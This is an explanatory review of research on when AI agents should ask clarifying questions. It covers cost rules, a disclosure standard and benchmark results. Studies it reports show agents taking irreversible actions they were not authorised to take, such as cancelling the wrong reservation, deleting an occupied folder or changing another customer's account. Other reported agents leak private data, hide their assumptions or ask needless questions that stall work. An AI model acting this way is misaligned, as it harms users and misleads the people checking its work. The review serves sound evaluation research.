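An agent often can't tell whether an error in a request will matter, because that depends on how the user will use the result. Confusing the IDs of citalopram and escitalopram does no harm in a table of molecular weights, since the two compounds have the same weight, but the user may paste the same IDs into a binding study next week. The agent can still check whether the error changes the output the user asked for. If it doesn't, the agent can report the result and add a sentence about the ID, so the user can correct it before the later study without waiting for the current answer.

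Another objection is that lookups settle nearly everything in practice. An agent that has read both records and the project's earlier messages may be 95% sure that the user meant aspirin, and an agent that waited for certainty would rarely finish a task. This is a fair point against reading "settle" as "prove", and it's why the odds have to enter the decision. But further looking doesn't always improve the odds, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove. Imagine two users who type the same aspirin request, one meaning aspirin and the other nalidixic acid. If nothing the agent can read differs between them, it is exactly as likely to go ahead without asking for one user as for the other. If what it reads differs a little, the two probabilities can differ only a little:

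|α₁ − α₂| ≤ TV(P₁, P₂)

Here α is the chance that the agent acts before asking anything, and P is the probability distribution of the transcript up to that point. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of transcripts. This limit also applies to more capable models. For example, a model that always guesses aspirin will be wrong for every user who meant nalidixic acid.

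A question asked at six in the evening, after the user has gone home, can hold up an overnight job until morning, and people who get too many questions start approving things without reading them. An agent can reduce both problems by checking the records first and asking at the start, while the user is still there. It can also put all its doubts in one message and carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the reply. For a task that takes seconds, though, even a well-timed question is more trouble than a wrong guess.

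The user may also be unable to answer. A chemist who copied a wrong ID from their notes may check it against those same notes and say it is right. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong customer's account 14 times after questioning whether they had the right one. In ten of those cases, the user's reply gave no way to tell the two accounts apart. In the other four, the agent had described the account as verified and the user told it to continue.

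A better question would use terms the user knows. A chemist may reflexively say yes to "Is CHEMBL5 correct?" but can answer "Do you want aspirin or nalidixic acid, an antibacterial?" without remembering any IDs. The engineer who gave the wrong Reynolds number for the cylinder may have to go back to the source of the numbers to answer. If no answer would distinguish the possibilities, asking makes the agent look careful but doesn't resolve anything.

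### Weighing a question against a wrong guess

The premises about cost and lookups combine into a rule. The agent should ask when

p × C > Q

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, C is the cost of a wrong guess and Q is the cost of the question.

To apply the rule to the aspirin request, suppose there is a 10% chance that the user meant the ID rather than the name, the analysis takes three hours, and a question takes five minutes of the user's time. Guessing aspirin wastes 0.10 × 180 = 18 minutes on average, which is more than five, so the agent should ask. At the same 10% risk, guessing and asking break even when the analysis takes 50 minutes. If the request needs only a ten-second database query, a guess wastes one second on average, so the agent should return the aspirin data and mention that CHEMBL5 is a different compound.

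The calculation for the long run treats three hours of computing as equal to three hours of the user's time. If instead the run needs no supervision and a minute of it is worth a tenth of a minute of the user's time, the average loss falls from 18 minutes to 1.8, and the agent should start the run and flag the problem.

The calculation also assumes that the user finds out about a wrong guess and repeats the run. If the agent doesn't say what it assumed, the user might spend a 40-hour week on the wrong compound. A 10% risk of that is an expected loss of four hours, even if the original query took ten seconds. An agent that decides not to ask should therefore still tell the user what it assumed, which keeps C small.

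Asking is less useful when the user might give a bad answer. Suppose the user tends to confirm whatever the agent suggests, so asking reduces the chance of error only from 10% to 8%. The question then saves an average of 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 minutes, which is less than the five minutes it takes.

Rules of this kind long predate language models. Zhao and colleagues cite Howard's 1966 work on the value of information and Horvitz's 1999 principles for software that shares control with its user. In practice, the hard part is estimating p. An agent that has missed the conflict is in effect setting p to zero, so no rule of this kind will make it ask.

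The agent can sometimes avoid the choice by running both readings. If each query takes ten seconds, it can return two labelled tables and the user can delete one. For the three-hour analysis, running both takes another three hours of computing, so it makes more sense when the user is away. The number of versions also grows quickly, since a request with three independent doubts, each with two readings, has eight.

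Another option is to take a reversible step. The agent could start the aspirin run while asking the question, then stop the run if the user wanted the other compound. If the reply takes 30 minutes, waiting for it always delays the result by that long, while starting at once does so only one time in ten. This works for a calculation because the agent can abandon it, but it wouldn't work for an order to a synthesis company that doesn't accept cancellations.

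### A standard without probabilities

Zhao and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require the agent to estimate p. They start from presupposition theory, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers take for granted. A user who says "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation matches the name. A listener normally accepts such an assumption unless somebody objects, and for an agent, a tool result can serve as the objection.

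The agent's evidence is the set of situations that could have produced what it has seen. The evidence entails a claim if the claim is true in all of those situations, refutes it if the claim is true in none of them, and otherwise leaves it open. A search that returns two matching reservations refutes the claim that only one fits. In the aspirin request, the record for CHEMBL5 refutes the claim that CHEMBL5 is aspirin but leaves open the claim that the user wants aspirin, because ChEMBL contains no information about what the user wants.

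An action is licensed, in their terms, if each claim behind it meets one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- **Settled:** the agent's evidence entails the claim.
- **Resolved:** the agent has presented the claim to the user as an open question, and the user has either decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has told the user about the doubt while it can still undo the action.

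Answering the quick aspirin query with a flag meets this standard, since the user can discard the table. The three-hour run would also meet it if the agent disclosed the doubt at the start, although under the cost rule the agent should ask, given the first set of values above. For irreversible actions, the standard is stricter than the cost rule because it requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a mix-up is, while the cost rule lets the agent proceed without doing either if p is small enough. If the search tool returns only the first match, the agent can never see whether a second record exists, so the standard requires it to ask every time.

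### When a second match is listed, counted or hidden

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the flight cancellation, each involving an irreversible action. They varied what the search tool returned when two records matched. Each agent ran each version of the search 80 times, with a system prompt that stated only its role. They tested 36 earlier agents from many developers, and ran three newer models on selected versions in October 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent took the action without asking.

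| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record (no fault) | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two matches, with no warning | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first match, and a note that others may exist | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
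| The first match, and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A count of the matching records and a full list of them both show that more than one record fits, but the earlier agents acted far more often after a count. The 18 that reliably acted when there was no fault did so 65% of the time after a count and 24% after a list. Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked separately. Several even mentioned it in their reasoning, so they knew about the second record, but still cancelled the reservation they could see.

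When the agent had a count, it could open the second record with one more call. The earlier agents acted in 8.4% of the runs in which they opened it and 73.9% of those in which they didn't. This doesn't prove that opening the record made them stop, because cautious agents may be more likely both to look and to ask. A comparison within one model is more convincing. When the team raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, it went from opening the second record in 8% of runs to 95%, and from acting in 95% to 3%. When only one record matched, it still acted almost every time.

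The three newer models always opened the counted record and then never acted. Without a warning, they acted about as often when there was a second record as when there was only one. The results with the note also fit the mathematical limit. The note is the same whether or not a second record exists, and with it the newer models also acted in only 4% to 13% of runs when there was just one. So they asked nearly every time, even when there was no second record to find.

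The team also added a line to the system prompt telling agents to report any ambiguity or contradiction and ask, instead of choosing for the user. This cut the earlier agents' rate of acting after a count from 54% to 9%, but only seven of the 36 agents became selective. Another 16 acted on no more than a quarter of the sound requests, so the line made them less likely to act whether or not a request was sound.

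Agents rarely disclosed the other match without prompting. When the team made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted after a count, and 11 of those told the user about the other match in half or fewer of the runs where they acted. Reversibility makes it acceptable to act first only if the user learns that there may be something to undo.

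### When the user says an occupied folder is empty

In another set of 16 tasks, the user states something false about the record itself, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The search result shows that the folder contains one item. These tasks are closer to the aspirin request, in which the user makes a false claim about CHEMBL5.

The earlier agents did better on these tasks. Of the 31 tested, 27 reliably acted when the claim was true. Those 27 acted in 95% of runs with a true claim and 28% of runs with a false one. The rate for false claims was almost the same whether the tool counted the item (28%) or listed it (29%). The three newer models always acted when the claim was true and never when it was false.

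Without the words "It is empty", the same 27 agents deleted the occupied folder in 67% of runs. Those deletions don't break the standard, because the user had asked the agent to delete the folder and had claimed nothing about its contents. Stating the assumption helps because it gives the agent something to check. When the user said the folder was empty, the share of runs in which agents opened its contents roughly tripled.

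The same technique backfired in the reservation tasks. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the rate at which the 18 reliable agents acted despite the count rose from 65% to 78%. GLM-4.7 opened the second reservation in 5% of runs, down from 79% without the user's assurance, and cancelled in 95%, up from 9%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to act on, but trust the user about any other record unless that record is in view. The two sets of tasks also differ in wording and subject, so this explanation is tentative. If it's right, how an agent handles the aspirin request could depend on its first search. An agent that opens CHEMBL5 can see the contradiction, while one that searches for "aspirin" may never find it.

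### Two customers with the same name

The team then used tau-bench, an existing benchmark in which agents serve the customers of a simulated online shop. One of its tools finds a customer by name and postcode and returns only the first match. This causes no errors with the original data, because no two customers share both details. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks and tested 13 of the earlier agents on them, with another language model playing the user.

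When the added customer came first in the database, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of that customer's data in more than 90%. They did neither when the added customer came second. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had never acted after seeing a count, changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations because the tool gave them no count.

The researchers compared the original tool with three replacements. The simulated user in these runs knew their street address and would give it if asked. Figures for the first three tools are averages over the two database orders.

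| Lookup tool | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (first match only) | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with part of the address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When only one customer had that name, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check caused no measurable loss. Returning every match let the agents see the conflict, but they often read both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated private details. With partly hidden addresses, the agents instead read out both options so the user could choose, and in 63.7% of the conversations where this could happen, they named the other customer's street.

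The two zeros in the last row follow from the design, because the tool never shows the agent a second account. The finding is that completion stayed high for honest users who know the address. A stranger who knew the address would also pass the check, so a real shop would still need a proper login.

A chemical database tool could make a similar check by requiring both a name and an ID and returning data only if they refer to the same compound. The aspirin request would then produce an error before the agent collected any data. The tool would need a rule for salts and stereoisomers, or it would block many valid requests.

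Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 418 lookup tools written for agents. Among those that limit the number of results and don't come from benchmarks, about two in five give no sign that more records exist. In most of those cases, the underlying service reports that there are more, but the tool's code drops this information. But nearly all of them return at least ten records, so two matching customers would both appear. The wrong-account figures therefore show what can happen with a bad tool, not how often it happens in real shops. A language model labelled the tools, and an author who checked 20 of them agreed with both labels on 18.

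### What developers tell agents to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, has always given loose advice on asking. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) summarises the February 2025 version, which had a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate". In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate. This resembles the premise that the fault must change the result, but it sets no threshold for when a question is worth asking.

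OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as guidance for models that must do more than interpret specific instructions while staying faithful to what people intend.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version tells the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request and to cover every reading of an ambiguous one if it can. The model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That description fits an agent that silently replaces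 CHEMBL5 with CHEMBL25.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The guidance also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on rules of action. These approaches needn't lead to different behaviour. In tests by Song and colleagues, most models from both companies were open about conflicting requirements.

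Instructions for particular tasks can be much more definite. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for one kind of job. LabClaw's *Chemical Compound Information Retrieval* is a skill for looking up compounds with ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools. Under this skill, the agent may ask for clarification only if the compound's name is highly ambiguous, like "vitamin E", or if several compounds share it. The agent should skip clarification if the user gives an unambiguous drug name or a specific identifier, such as a PubChem CID, a ChEMBL ID or a SMILES string. The aspirin request includes both an unambiguous name and a specific identifier, so the agent should not ask.

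The rule makes sense if the identifier is right, since an ID normally removes ambiguity. If the identifier is wrong, the skill's sample code can fail in two ways. The code has separate branches for a CID, a SMILES string and a name, but none for a ChEMBL ID. An agent that followed it exactly would look up "aspirin", ignore CHEMBL5 and return the right data without noticing the conflict.

The result would be worse if the user had written "aspirin" beside the PubChem CID of nalidixic acid. The code would take the chemical properties from that CID, then search ChEMBL for "aspirin" and use the first result. The profile would combine nalidixic acid's molecular weight with aspirin's protein targets.

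The skill does require the agent to establish the compound's identity in both databases, so a careful model might compare the two structures, but the sample code doesn't compare them. The skill also requires the agent to hide all details of the search from the user. A small change to the skill would remove most of the risk by letting the agent skip the question only if the name and the identifier lead to the same compound.

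### What scientists want to check

Many researchers want agents to show their search. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from November 2026, reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about using agents in their own work. Several described checking AI answers against the original publications. They worried about confident replies with subtle errors, and about tools that reinforce an assumption by retrieving only the studies that support it.

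Ai2 concludes that a correct answer wasn't enough for researchers, who may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they requested and what information it used along the way. By that standard, an agent that corrects the aspirin request without saying so fails even when its guess is right, because the chemist can't see that it departed from the request. An agent should arguably also ask about choices the scientist would have to defend, such as leaving out a group of samples, because the scientist remains responsible for the published result.

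The 17 participants came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so the sample can't show how common these views are. The published findings also don't measure how many interruptions the scientists would accept in exchange for more control, which is the number needed to apply the cost rule. Ai2 proposes working with scientists to develop a benchmark that tests whether agents follow the standards of each field. One test might check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence, and another might compare an agent's data processing with an established human workflow.

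## Whether agents ask at the right times

To apply the cost rule, an agent must estimate reasonably well how likely its guess is to be wrong. Researchers call this calibration. A calibrated agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so when it says it is 80% sure the user meant aspirin, it should be right about 80% of the time. Researchers also use "calibrated" to describe an agent that asks for clarification when it is needed and otherwise proceeds.

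An agent can be calibrated in its stated confidence but not in when it asks, or the reverse. Suppose 2% of a laboratory's requests contain a fault, and an agent gives every request a 2% chance of being faulty. Its confidence is accurate, but it doesn't help the agent choose which requests to ask about. Another agent might give every faulty request a 60% chance of being faulty and every sound one a 40% chance. These estimates are far from the true frequencies of 100% and 0%, but if the agent asked whenever its estimate passed 50%, it would ask about every faulty request and no sound ones.

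All the studies in this section test the second sense, or one half of it. In *AgentAbstain*, for example, Liu and colleagues call holding back a "calibrated" decision, but they score what the agents did rather than any confidence the agents stated.

### Question precision, question recall and Ask-F1

Two numbers describe how well an agent's questions match the faults in front of it:

- Question precision (P) = questions that address a real fault / all questions asked
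- Question recall (R) = real faults that some question addresses / all real faults

Over-asking lowers precision and under-asking lowers recall. Their harmonic mean combines them into one score, known as Ask-F1 after its use in the benchmark *HiL-Bench*:

Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose a chemist's requests contain four faults, and the agent asks ten questions, three of which each address a different fault. Precision is 30%, recall is 75%, and Ask-F1, their harmonic mean, is 43%. An ordinary average would be 52.5%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so an agent that asks many useless questions gets a low score even if it addresses most of the faults. An agent that asked just one question, which addressed one fault, would have 100% precision but 25% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 40%.

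Ask-F1 can still reward constant asking if the test includes no sound requests as controls. An agent that answers every request with "Is this identifier right?" scores 100% for precision, recall and Ask-F1 on a test of 100 requests that all contain a wrong identifier. If 100 sound requests are added, half of the same agent's questions are unnecessary and its Ask-F1 falls to 67%. In a laboratory where 2% of identifiers are wrong, the same behavior would score about 4%.

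*SCICONVBENCH* has this gap, although its precision score penalises unnecessary questions when a request is faulty. HEPLocalAgent, the collider agent, had the opposite weakness. It made no errors on sound requests but missed many faults in others.

Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, but which matters more depends on how much time each kind of error wastes. Before a week-long simulation, a missed fault wastes far more time than a needless question, so recall matters more. For a ten-second query, precision matters more because the needless question wastes more time.

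### Why most alarms can be false

Faults are much rarer in ordinary work than in most tests, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 2% of requests are faulty, and an agent catches 90% of the faults while raising a false alarm on 5% of the sound requests. Among 1,000 requests:

- 20 are faulty, and the agent raises an alarm on 18 of them.
- 980 are sound, and the agent raises an alarm on 49 of them.

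The agent raises 67 alarms and is right in 18, or about 27%. In general, if b is the share of faulty requests, H the share of faults caught and F the share of sound requests that set off an alarm,

share of alarms that are right = b × H / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

If half the requests were faulty, as in a test that pairs each planted fault with one clean control, 95% of the same agent's alarms would be correct. A developer who saw only the test result would have no reason to expect the complaints.

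When faults are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more faults. Even if an agent caught all 20 faults, only 29% of its alarms would be correct, because the 49 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the figure to 65%.

A success rate of 27% may be acceptable, depending on how much time each fault would have wasted. Using the earlier figures, answering 67 questions at five minutes each takes the user about five and a half hours. If each of the 18 faults would have spoiled a three-hour analysis, the questions save 54 hours. If each would have spoiled a ten-second query, the questions save three minutes. This calculation assumes that the user reads the 67th question as carefully as the first, which is doubtful when nearly three in four have been pointless. The 2% rate is also an assumption, and the true rate will differ between laboratories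 and types of request.

### Questions to simulated researchers

*PersonaScienceBench*, which Wu and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether an agent's questions depend on who is answering them. In each of its 200 tasks, a language model plays a researcher who knows things the agent doesn't. Four researchers have profiles, typically with about 200 attributes each. One has a business background and prefers brief messages, and another is an agronomist who wants detail and familiar methods. A fifth setting gives the simulated researcher no profile. The agent never sees the profiles and must infer the researcher's preferences from the conversation.

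Most of the tasks don't show whether an agent would ask unprompted. In 160 of them, the agent must present a plan for approval and later present its results, and Wu and colleagues point out that a required exchange isn't evidence of initiative. The other 40 tasks, from *SCICONVBENCH*, let the agent decide whether to ask, and it can ask up to ten questions before writing its specification.

On those 40 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's question recall hardly depended on the researcher. The differences between pairs of settings ranged from −0.28 to 4.55 percentage points, and none was statistically significant, though with so few tasks the test could easily miss a real difference of a few points. Averaged over all five source benchmarks, Astra wrote about 1,100 more tokens (word pieces) per task for the talkative agronomist than for the researcher without a profile, but there was no clear sign that it found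 more of the faults. The benchmark also records question precision, but the main comparison between researchers covers only recall.

Wu and colleagues also report fact recovery, the share of deliberately withheld facts that came out during the conversation. This measure applies only to requests with missing information. The next table shows it alongside the agents' average task scores. For some models, the average excludes some of the 200 tasks, and for GPT-6 Astra it covers only 121.

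| Model | Withheld facts recovered | Average task score with the four researchers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 50.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.2% | 44.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.6% | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 32.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.9% | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.4% | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 48.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.1% | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.2% | 32.9 |

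Good scientific work and good questioning don't always go together. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a much higher task score than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, but recovered fewer of the missing facts. In *SCICONVBENCH*, Astra sometimes drew out every missing fact and still didn't produce an acceptable specification. This happened in 20% to 42% of its failed conversations with the four profiled researchers, and in none of those with the researcher who had no profile.

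Opus 5.5's 99% should be read with caution. Fact recovery ignores how many questions the agent asked, so an agent that always used all ten could score well. The same model also plays both the agent and the researcher in each test, so a model that volunteers information freely as the researcher makes its own questions look better. Wu and colleagues also calculated the figures for different models in different ways, so small gaps between rows mean little.

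In one of the published conversations, the simulated researcher volunteers information. The request was to find how much a vertical bar stretches under its own weight. Astra asked whether the bar was uniform, fixed at the top, free at the bottom and loaded only by its own weight. The researcher said yes and added the formula for the force at each height, which Astra hadn't asked for. Covering four assumptions in one yes-or-no question is efficient when the guesses are right, but a researcher in a hurry might say yes without checking all four.

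In another conversation, Astra worked on a gene-expression task that required a plan review. Before doing any analysis, it reported that one sample was labelled as brain tissue but had an ID ending in "_bl", an ending used elsewhere for blood. It proposed to trust the label. It also said that the question didn't define "negligible effects" and explained how it would interpret the phrase. Later, Astra found that the statistics software in the approved plan wasn't installed and asked for permission to use a different method in Python. The researcher agreed, on condition that Astra label the results as coming from the substitute. Astra raised each doubt while it could still affect the work, as a scientist would hope. But the researcher had opened by asking it to inspect the file, separate documented requirements from assumptions and list the uncertainties, and few real requests include such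 instructions.

### An agent that doesn't ask which box

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) left the decision to ask entirely to the agent. One of its three settings is ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent carries out school-level experiments by typing commands. A typical task is to measure a substance's melting point, then choose the red box if it is above 150°C and the green box if it is below. The researchers altered such tasks by removing the rule that links results to boxes, or the direction of a comparison. In the altered melting-point task, the agent was told to choose "the box" in both cases. Because these changes remove information without adding anything false, they test whether an agent asks about missing information, not whether it challenges a false premise.

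Each agent attempted 150 tasks in three versions: intact, missing a requirement with questions allowed, and missing a requirement with questions blocked. If the agent asked about the missing requirement, it received the full original task. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 84.0% of the intact tasks. When a requirement was missing, it succeeded on 52.0% if it could ask questions and 35.3% if it couldn't.

Sol asked for clarification in only 32 of the 150 damaged tasks, and each time it asked, it received the full task. This raised the number of successes from 53 to 78. In 62 cases, Sol succeeded with the intact task but failed with the damaged one even though it could have asked, and in 59 of those it asked nothing. In some of the failures the team inspected, the agent chose a different box.

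The other two settings help show whether Sol was ever right not to ask. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the instructions were only mildly damaged. "Put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", which still makes the goal fairly clear. Sol never asked, and its success rate fell from 94.7% to 90.0%, so a question would have been a nuisance in most cases.

The damage in WebShop, a simulated online shop, was closer to a false premise, because the team added a requirement that conflicted with an existing one, such as a second size for the same rug. Sol asked in about a fifth of the tasks where a rule was missing, but it never asked about these contradictions in 150 attempts. They reduced its successes only from 54 to 47, partly because it failed most of the intact tasks anyway. This result comes from one model in a shop simulation, but several models showed the same weakness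 with contradictory collider requests.

A second experiment by the same team suggests why agents don't ask for clarification. The researchers took 400 moments from the middle of real runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving everything else on the screen. They told the agents they could ask for clarification. An agent that relied on its instructions would have to ask, because it no longer had any.

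In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking for clarification in 36.7% of its responses, even though it had no information about the experiment's purpose. It usually asked when the next step was open, but often failed to ask when the next step looked obvious. For example, after someone has poured two ingredients into the same beaker, the obvious next step is to mix them. Sol acted in 301 of 500 responses in situations like this, but in only 10 of 570 when the next step was open, such as when the beaker held only one ingredient.

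This suggests that agents will probably miss false premises, because a request with a false premise usually has an obvious next step. For example, "Collect the binding data for aspirin (CHEMBL5)" looks ready to run.

Agents often detected that information was missing but acted without asking for it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that the task requirements were missing in 95% of the cases where it acted in ScienceWorld. In WebShop, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user had stated no goal, then inferred from its own selection of grey curtains that the user wanted grey, and bought them. Sol acknowledged the missing requirements in only about 1% of its ScienceWorld actions, but its explanations were very short, so it may have noticed more often than it said.

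### Tests with a sound twin for every faulty task

The ScienceWorld result measures only under-asking. *AgentAbstain*, by Liu and colleagues, measures both under-asking and over-asking with 263 pairs of tasks, each made up of a sound task and a faulty version of it. An agent must handle both tasks correctly to get a pair right, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero. An agent that acted at random with probability a, whatever the task, would get a pair right with probability a × (1 − a), which is at most 25%.

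On average, the 17 models handled both tasks in a pair correctly 45.7% of the time. They handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the faulty ones. If success on the sound task were independent of success on the faulty one, they would have handled both correctly in about 48% of pairs, which is close to the actual result. Whether a model can do a task is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will notice when the task is faulty. On average, models were very slightly less likely to hold back on a faulty task if they had completed the sound version.

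The two best models got nearly the same share of pairs right, but that score doesn't show how much they differed on sound and faulty tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of pairs right. It handled 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the faulty ones correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% of pairs right, with 76.5% of the sound tasks and 79.0% of the faulty ones. A user with many routine jobs would probably prefer Gemini, while one with expensive equipment would probably prefer Claude.

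These scores cover refusals as well as questions, and they hide the base-rate problem because half the tasks are faulty. An agent that wrongly held back on one sound task in ten would lose few points, but in a laboratory where 2% of requests are faulty, most of the requests it held back on would be sound.

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that can ask questions with agents that can't. The team took tasks that at least two of three models could solve and introduced one of four faults into each: an unclear goal, a false premise, a missing or wrong value, or ambiguous wording. Seven models, the newest from around the start of 2026, then attempted the tasks either without being able to ask questions or with a set of question types available. A language model that knew the user's original intention played the user.

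In database and operating-system tasks, being able to ask questions helped agents with all four faults. Averaged over the seven models, it raised success by about 20 percentage points when a value was missing or wrong, but by only about 8 when a premise was false. (Two parts of the paper give different results for GPT-5.2 without questions, but leaving that model out gives nearly the same results.) Asking may have helped less with false premises because an agent can run a command without noticing them, whereas it has to fill in a missing value first.

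Agents also often used risky tools, such as ones that change files, without asking first. On tasks that involved these tools, Bao and colleagues recorded whether the agent either asked first or avoided the risky tool altogether. Agents did one or the other about 29% of the time when the task had a false premise or a faulty value, compared with nearly 60% when the user's goal was unclear.

In tasks that used outside web services, giving agents the option to ask made results worse, and success on ambiguously worded requests fell by 25 points. Some agents started writing malformed commands after they switched into conversation. Others went back to the user after an ordinary technical error and gave up on tasks they could have finished by trying again. Counting needless questions on sound requests would have helped to explain this, but the sound versions were used only to measure what the agents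 could do with correct instructions.

### Questions that miss what the user left out

An agent can ask at the right time but about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a web browser on behalf of different people. A language model rewrote 74 fully specified tasks in the words of different users, such as a retired person with little technical experience, often leaving something out or adding a condition. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions.

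Across nine models, average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the rewritten requests. Agents rarely asked questions, averaging fewer than one for every five runs (609 questions in the main experiment's 3,330 runs).

Only 24% of the questions agents asked were about a requirement the user had omitted. This figure slightly understates their precision, because some users wanted to approve a message before the agent sent it, and asking for that approval was appropriate even though nothing was missing from the request. GPT-5.2 had about the same hit rate for planted conflicts in the fluid-mechanics cases of *SCICONVBENCH*.

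Li and colleagues then required Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Completion on the rewritten requests didn't improve, moving from 43.4% to 42.1%. On the original requests, which were already complete, Astra completed 17 of the 36 tasks that required an action, down from 21, because the simulated user responded by adding conditions that weren't in the task. The checker still graded against the original task, so part of the drop comes from scoring, and four tasks in one run is a small difference. Even so, this is one of the few direct tests of whether needless questions make an agent's results worse.

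Asking better questions would have recovered only some of the lost points. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user said but made a mistake. Only 17% lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned.

Some differences in asking are a matter of style. In *AgentHabit*, Song and colleagues describe a parent who wants to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. Both responses are reasonable. The study records when agents ask but doesn't assess whether they should, so it covers the second sense of calibration only loosely. It also found a more worrying pattern, common among models from Qwen and Google, of neither asking nor stating assumptions. For example, an agent might plan a trip around driving without saying so, and a traveller without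 a car might book a room before finding out.

Users can't reliably learn a model's habits by asking it. Song and colleagues asked models to describe their typical behaviour. The descriptions matched what the models most often did for only about half of the 23 kinds of behaviour studied.

### How well a simulated user stands in for a person

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model that plays the user. The model is cheap and always available, and it can answer the same question hundreds of times under controlled conditions. But it usually has the correct version of the request, unlike a chemist who copied the wrong ID from their notes.

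*Ask2Decide* (November 2026) compared simulated users with people. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it. For a simulated user that the researchers hadn't adjusted to behave like people, the figure was only 7%. An agent that relied on this feedback would therefore be corrected more often in tests with this simulated user than with people.

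The difference affects how much time a question saves. In the earlier example, the agent had a 10% risk of guessing wrong before a three-hour analysis. Asking would save an average of 16.7 minutes if it removed 93% of that risk, as with simulated users, and 10.3 minutes if it removed 57%, as with real users. Both savings exceed the five minutes that the question takes. For a one-hour analysis, the averages fall to 5.6 and 3.4 minutes, so asking would be worthwhile in a test with simulated users but not in real use. These figures are only a rough guide, because people may do better when an agent asks them directly about the doubtful point than when they comment on a whole plan.

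*Ask2Decide* also casts doubt on scores that count only how much an agent finds out. Its agents uncovered the facts that should decide the task only slightly more often than irrelevant facts. An agent that asks about everything will find the important facts too. The fact-recovery scores in *PersonaScienceBench* include no comparison with irrelevant facts, so they can't show whether Opus 5.5 knew what to ask or just asked many questions.

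Other comparisons with people have had similar results. Li and colleagues cite one in which 451 people took the place of the simulated customers in tau-bench, the online-shop benchmark. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people and gave more complete information at the start, which leaves an agent with less to ask about.

Giving the simulated user a personality makes the answers more varied and affects how often agents succeed. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, agents succeeded about 67% of the time with a logical, precise user and 57% with one who avoided giving details. Another simulated user lacks confidence and tends to reply by asking what the agent would recommend. If a chemist answered the question about aspirin and nalidixic acid that way, the agent would still lack the information it had asked for.

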